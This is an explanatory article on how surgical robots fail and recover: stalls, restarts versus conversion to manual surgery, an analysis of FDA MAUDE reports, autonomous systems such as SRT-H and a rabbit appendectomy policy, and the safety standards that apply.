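A veterinarian used a surgical robot to remove a live pig's gallbladder. The robotic part of the operation lasted 32.5 minutes, and the console caused no interruptions. But the robot on the patient's side stalled for 3.7 minutes and needed a software restart. The pig showed no abnormal signs in the following week. A patient depends on every part of the system, so a record of the console alone would be an incomplete account of the operation.

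The surgeon monitors this chain and will probably notice within a second or two if an instrument stops following the surgeon's hands or the picture freezes. The surgeon can therefore catch many failures that could remain silent in a driverless car. But the surgeon sees only what the camera shows, and an instrument can burn an organ just outside the picture. In Kim and Shim's robot, the controls also transmit no force, so the operator can't feel when an instrument presses too hard.

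### Recoverable and non-recoverable faults

The robot also checks itself, for example by comparing two sensors on the same joint. When it finds a fault that it can't correct, the staff can reset it and continue if the fault is *recoverable*, but they have to stop using it for that operation if the fault is *non-recoverable* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*).

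Recoverable and non-recoverable faults both stop the robot. A fault is called recoverable if the robot can work again after a restart, whether or not the patient can tolerate the wait. Two sensors that disagree because of a brief electrical disturbance may agree again after a reset, but a broken sensor will keep triggering the error.

### Why no single response is always safe

For many faults, the best immediate response is to hold the instruments still, but the patient's body keeps moving. If a surgical robot is gripping tissue when it stops, each breath may pull against the rigid instrument, and a cough could tear the tissue.

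When a surgical robot stalls, pulling its instruments out is dangerous if their jaws are closed on tissue or a needle is halfway through a stitch. Opening the jaws would free the instruments, but it could create a worse problem if one of them is pinching a bleeding vessel or holding the liver out of the way. If the camera has failed too, the staff can't see whether it is safe to move anything.

The right response can also differ between parts of the same robot. Electrosurgical instruments cut tissue or seal vessels with an electric current. If one stalls with the current on, it keeps burning the same spot, so the current should usually stop at once. The instrument beside it, however, may need to keep its grip. A robot that cuts all power, as in a Category 0 stop, might therefore prevent a burn but also loosen that grip.

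A stall can end in a sudden movement. In November 2013, Intuitive recalled some da Vinci arms because friction inside them could make them stall. If the surgeon pushed through the resistance, the instrument could jump as it caught up with the controls.

Humanoid surgical robots would add the problem of balance. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes gallbladder operations on two live pigs in which one humanoid, controlled by a surgeon at a console, held the instruments while another held the camera and pulled tissue aside. A robot standing on its own legs can't hold an instrument still without power. Fixing its body to the floor or the operating table would remove that danger but weaken the case for using a humanoid.

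### Switching to surgery without the robot

When the team can't or won't continue with the robot, it *converts* the operation to another method. The exact procedure depends on the robot and the patient, but it usually includes these steps:

1. The surgeon stops moving the controls, and the team reads the error message and decides whether to try a restart.
2. The staff turn off any electrosurgical current and check what each instrument is holding.
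3. An assistant opens the jaws, if necessary with a hand tool that works without power, and withdraws the instruments.
4. The staff detach the robot's arms from the tubes in the patient's body wall and move the robot away.
5. The surgeon leaves the console, which is not sterile, and puts on a sterile gown and gloves.
6. The surgeon continues with hand-held instruments through the same small cuts (laparoscopic surgery) or makes a larger one (open surgery).

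Some of these steps can overlap, and an assistant who is already sterile can press on a bleeding vessel while the surgeon gets ready. A team that has rehearsed the sequence should be faster, particularly if everyone knows who opens the jaws and who moves the robot.

The decision whether to restart first can be difficult. Suppose a restart takes 4 minutes and a conversion takes 10. If the restart works with probability *p*, trying it first takes an average of

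4 + 10(1 − *p*) minutes,

which beats an immediate conversion if *p* is above 0.4. But if the restart fails, the team has spent 14 minutes. A patient losing 100 ml of blood a minute would by then have lost 1.4 litres instead of 1 litre, out of about 5 litres in an adult. It can therefore be right to convert immediately even when a restart would probably work.

These times are invented, though they are close to the 3.7-minute stall in the pig operation. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted conversions but did not measure how long they took. They describe a chest operation in which a failed electronic part caused a non-recoverable error. The surgeon decided to have the camera operated by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, the patient lost the carbon dioxide that holds the working space open, and the patient was then injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute the outcome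 to a combination of causes, including poor training for such errors and possibly the surgeon's decision.

### Fourteen years of US reports

MAUDE is the FDA's public database of suspected problems with medical devices. Alemzadeh and colleagues used a program to extract and analyse its reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, then checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 events, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic operations in the United States in that period.

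Robots did not necessarily cause the deaths recorded in the database. Only five of the 144 deaths were in reports that described a technical problem. Of the 86 death reports from before 2013 that the researchers read, half attributed the death to the inherent risks of surgery, and almost a third gave little or no information about the cause.

The table shows what happened in reports of technical problems. One report can appear in several rows or columns.

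| Problem | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Restarts | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 23 | 1 | 231 | 330 |
| Lost or poor picture | 275 | 18 | 0 | 53 | 145 |
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 3 | 38 |
| Sparks or damaged covers on instrument tips | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Unintended movement, or an instrument not working | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 31 | 93 |
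| Other, such as damaged cables | 5,092 | 55 | 1 | 20 | 62 |

A system error means that the robot's own checks found a problem and stopped it. These errors led to conversion to non-robotic surgery in 62% of the reports and to a recorded injury in 4%. Sparks and damaged tip covers led to conversion in fewer than 2% of the reports but to injury in 17%, often because the current burnt tissue it was not meant to reach.

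One would expect this difference between stalls and silent failures. A system error interrupts the operation and gives the team a chance to respond, while a small hole in an instrument's cover may go unnoticed until current has escaped. Since only two of the 1,111 reports mention a restart, the robots' own checks probably detected few of these faults. Testing the insulation before each operation might be a better way to prevent them, and any delays would occur before surgery rather than during it.

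Technical problems led to 246 postponements. Staff found at least 1,019 of the problems before the operation started, and these accounted for 20 of the postponements. In many of the other 226, the patient may already have been under anaesthetic, so even a stop that caused no injury could mean the patient had to be prepared for surgery twice.

The interruptions were also more common in complex surgery. From 2007 to 2013, there were about 90 reported conversions per 100,000 chest, head and neck operations, compared with 29 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. The researchers suggest that chest, head and neck teams had harder operations and less experience with the robot. The exact ratio is uncertain because the researchers had to estimate how many operations those teams performed.

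### Why the reports give no failure rate

Dividing the malfunction reports by the number of operations gives 0.46%, or about one in 220. But hospitals that published their own figures found malfunctions in 3% of operations on average. The gap is wider for conversions caused by malfunctions. The database contains 630, or 0.036% of operations, while the hospitals averaged 0.9%, about 25 times as high. Some of those hospitals used early robots and had little experience, but under-reporting probably explains much of the difference.

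US rules make some under-reporting of malfunctions likely. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they recurred. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but don't have to report malfunctions. If a robot stops for four minutes and the patient recovers normally, a busy team may tell the manufacturer little or nothing.

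Misclassified reports also make failures and injuries harder to count. Reporters filed 468 of the 536 system errors under "Other" instead of "Malfunction", so anyone who counted only malfunctions would miss 87% of the cases in which a robot detected its own fault. Alemzadeh and colleagues also found 160 events with patient injuries that reporters had not filed as injuries.

A rise in reports does not prove that robots have become less reliable. The annual number of reports grew about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the number of operations grew tenfold. But the manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012, and publicity about the safety of robotic surgery increased in early 2013. The rate of reported injuries and deaths per operation stayed roughly constant from 2007.

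Silent failures are the hardest to count because someone has to notice a problem before they can report it. If a slightly miscalibrated arm damages tissue and the patient develops an infection three days later, the surgeon may reasonably record the infection as an ordinary complication. Robots keep logs that could help investigators, but someone has to suspect the robot before anyone checks them. A hospital could compare the logs from a random sample of operations, including ones that seemed to go well, with the patients' outcomes.

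These figures also predate the da Vinci Xi, introduced in 2014, and the da Vinci 5, which the FDA cleared in 2024, so today's rates may be much lower. But the number of operations is much higher. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025. If malfunctions forced conversion in only 0.1% of them, the lowest rate among the hospitals in the older studies, that would be about 3,150 conversions a year.

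### A robot that acts by itself

Researchers grade surgical robots from Level 0, with no autonomy, to Level 5, with full autonomy. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a review of 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. The review rated 86% of them Level 1, where the robot only assists the surgeon, and 6% Level 3, where the robot has conditional autonomy. It found no Level 4 or 5 robots in clinical use. The AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue by itself, follows a plan the surgeon has set and counts as Level 2.

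A team led from Johns Hopkins University showed that a learned policy could carry out a longer part of an operation. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that their system clipped and cut the tubes attached to eight pig gallbladders without human intervention. The organs came from dead animals, and none had been in the training data. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the procedure had 17 steps. The robot had to place three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct, then cut each tube between the clips.

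SRT-H uses two neural networks to control a da Vinci robot. Every three seconds, the upper network takes the five latest pictures from the camera inside the work area and produces three outputs:

- the next task, such as "grab gallbladder"
- a flag that shows whether the robot needs to correct a mistake
- a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right

The lower network receives the task if the flag is off and the correction if it is on. It then turns that instruction and the current pictures into about two seconds of movement.

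The researchers trained the system on about 18,000 short demonstrations, which *ImitateCholec* makes available to other researchers. Some show normal work. In others, according to the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned an instrument and then showed how to recover. The lower network therefore learned both how to perform the task and what to do after a mistake.

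In the tests, this let the robot correct itself without stopping. Videos show the clip applier heading for both tubes at once, then shifting to clip only one. In other cases, the robot overshoots its target or fails to grasp the gallbladder and tries again. According to The Robot Report, a person can also correct the robot by speaking to it, such as by telling it to move its left arm a little to the left.

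Unlike most safeguards, correcting small mistakes reduces silent failures without adding stalls. But it works best for the kinds of mistakes the researchers predicted. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that his team had to predict how the robot might go wrong and add those situations to the training data. A mistake that nobody predicted may not be flagged.

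The flag, a kind of runtime monitor, was right 95% of the time, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. The network chose the right correction out of 18 in 70% of cases. At one decision every three seconds, the flag would be wrong about five times in five minutes. Most of these errors may do no harm, since the next decision follows so soon, but one just before a cut could matter. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the flag's errors were failures to catch a mistake. If only 5% of moments needed correction, a flag that was always off would be right 95% of the time.

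### How much eight successes prove

Eight successes in eight attempts are impressive, but a robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have about a one in 20 chance of the same result. High reliability is difficult because the procedure is long. If each of the 17 steps succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole procedure succeeds 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷), and the robot would complete eight in a row about a quarter of the time.

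Simulation could provide many more attempts. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) compares simulated and real tests of a one-camera version of SRT-H, using clipping and cutting tasks on nine pig tissues. But a simulator may be least accurate in rare situations such as heavy bleeding, where engineers most need to know how the robot fails.

Removed organs don't bleed or move with the animal's breath. The researchers simulated blood with red dye, and the robot still worked well although it had not been trained on tissue that looked like this. But the dye only changed how the tissue looked, whereas a cut vessel keeps bleeding until someone closes it. A robot that stops to recover from a mistake therefore has much more time in such a test than it would in a patient.

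The robot also had people beside it. It paused automatically when someone needed to load a clip or change a tool, and researchers could step in at any time. In a small comparison, it was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon. Krieger told Science Friday that his team ran it slowly so they could intervene, and that a surgeon would always supervise it in practice.

A surgeon who controls the instruments notices at once when one doesn't move as directed, but supervising a robot means predicting what it is about to do and recognising when its plan is wrong, which is more like the job of the safety operator in Tempe. Running the robot slowly gives the surgeon more time to do this, but it also prolongs the anaesthetic and makes it harder to stay attentive.

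### Tests on living animals

*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* describes an earlier system, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), that stitched intestines in four living pigs. Its stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons in that setting. But STAR relied on markers placed on the tissue, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, while SRT-H used ordinary camera images. In July 2025, Krieger said SRT-H would next be tested in live pigs, and then in people if it proved safe.

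In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported that a learned policy had removed the appendix from living rabbits. They fitted sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four rabbits. The policy then used two robot arms to operate on four other rabbits and completed the operation in three of them.

The surgeon had to help more than planned. The policy's view covers only 0.2 seconds, which is too short to tell whether it should be grasping, lifting or cutting, so a second network was supposed to identify the stage of the operation from the video. That network failed when a different camera was used in the live operations, a change a human would barely notice, so the surgeon selected the stage by pressing a key.

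A reasonable rule in this second network could also make an error worse. Because the stages come in a fixed order, the network could only move forward. This kept it from switching back and forth the way the labels did in Tempe, but if it moved to the cutting stage too early, it could not return to the lifting stage by itself.

Small timing errors mattered too. In an earlier version of the sensors, the instrument depth reading lagged by about a third of a second. In simulation, the policy completed the lifting stage in 81% of attempts when the researchers corrected such delays in the training data and in 19% when they didn't. The uncorrected data looked normal, so a check for missing or impossible values would not have found the problem.

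The robot could switch on the electrosurgical current, its most dangerous action, only if five conditions were met. The policy's output had to exceed a threshold and signal for the current twice in a row. The jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed, someone had to have armed the system, and the operator had to permit the current with a separate control. This design is sensible when the current only cuts, but if the robot also used it to seal a bleeding vessel, a condition that wrongly kept the current off would leave the patient bleeding.

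These gates don't stop an instrument from moving into the wrong place. The robot's controller allowed speeds of up to 50 mm a second. If the surgeon took one second to notice a mistake and stop the robot, an instrument moving at full speed would travel 5 cm, far enough to do serious damage inside a rabbit. The supervising surgeon can correct a slow drift or a wrong choice of stage, but limits built into the robot have to handle fast errors.

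### What standards and regulators require

Surgical robots have to meet IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment. It requires equipment to remain safe after any single fault, or at least keep the risk acceptable. IEC 80601-2-77, first published in 2019, adds to and modifies the general standard for robotically assisted surgery.

This rule also covers hidden faults. If a device relies on two safeguards, the maker must show either that a failure of the first will be detected before the second fails, or that the second is very unlikely to fail during the device's life. For example, a device whose backup brake has been broken for months would not comply just because its main brake still works.

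The manufacturer also has to identify the robot's *essential performance*, meaning the clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. For a surgical robot, these might include holding an instrument steady. The manufacturer sets limits for each function, both in normal use and after a single fault. Because no single state is always safe, the general standard leaves the manufacturer to decide whether the robot should hold, release or withdraw, but the manufacturer must analyse the risks and justify its choice.

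For handover, the general standard requires a way to free the patient quickly and safely if the equipment breaks down, loses power or makes an emergency stop. One way is a hand tool that opens an instrument's jaws without power. The standard doesn't define "quickly" in minutes, and the time also depends on the hospital's staff, whose training an equipment standard can't ensure.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires makers of devices with software to reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible. If a patient's safety depends on an external power supply, the device must have an alarm for power failure, so that at least this failure is not silent.

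The US FDA has cleared most surgical robots by comparing them with devices already on sale. Its guidance on human factors recommends that makers test critical tasks with representative users. Those tasks should include removing the instruments after a fault, because a team may do this only once in several years. Alemzadeh and colleagues also recommend simulators that train surgical teams to handle technical problems.

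This system is less suited to a robot that decides for itself where to cut. The rule about single faults mostly covers what happens when a part breaks, but a learned policy can choose the wrong tube even when every part works. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* calls for real-time fail-safe mechanisms and for new forms of regulation that account for decisions shared between surgeon and machine. A practical test would interrupt an autonomous robot at each stage of an operation and measure how long a surgeon takes to gain full control. The longest of those times would matter more than the average, because the patient could be bleeding during the stage with the slowest handover.
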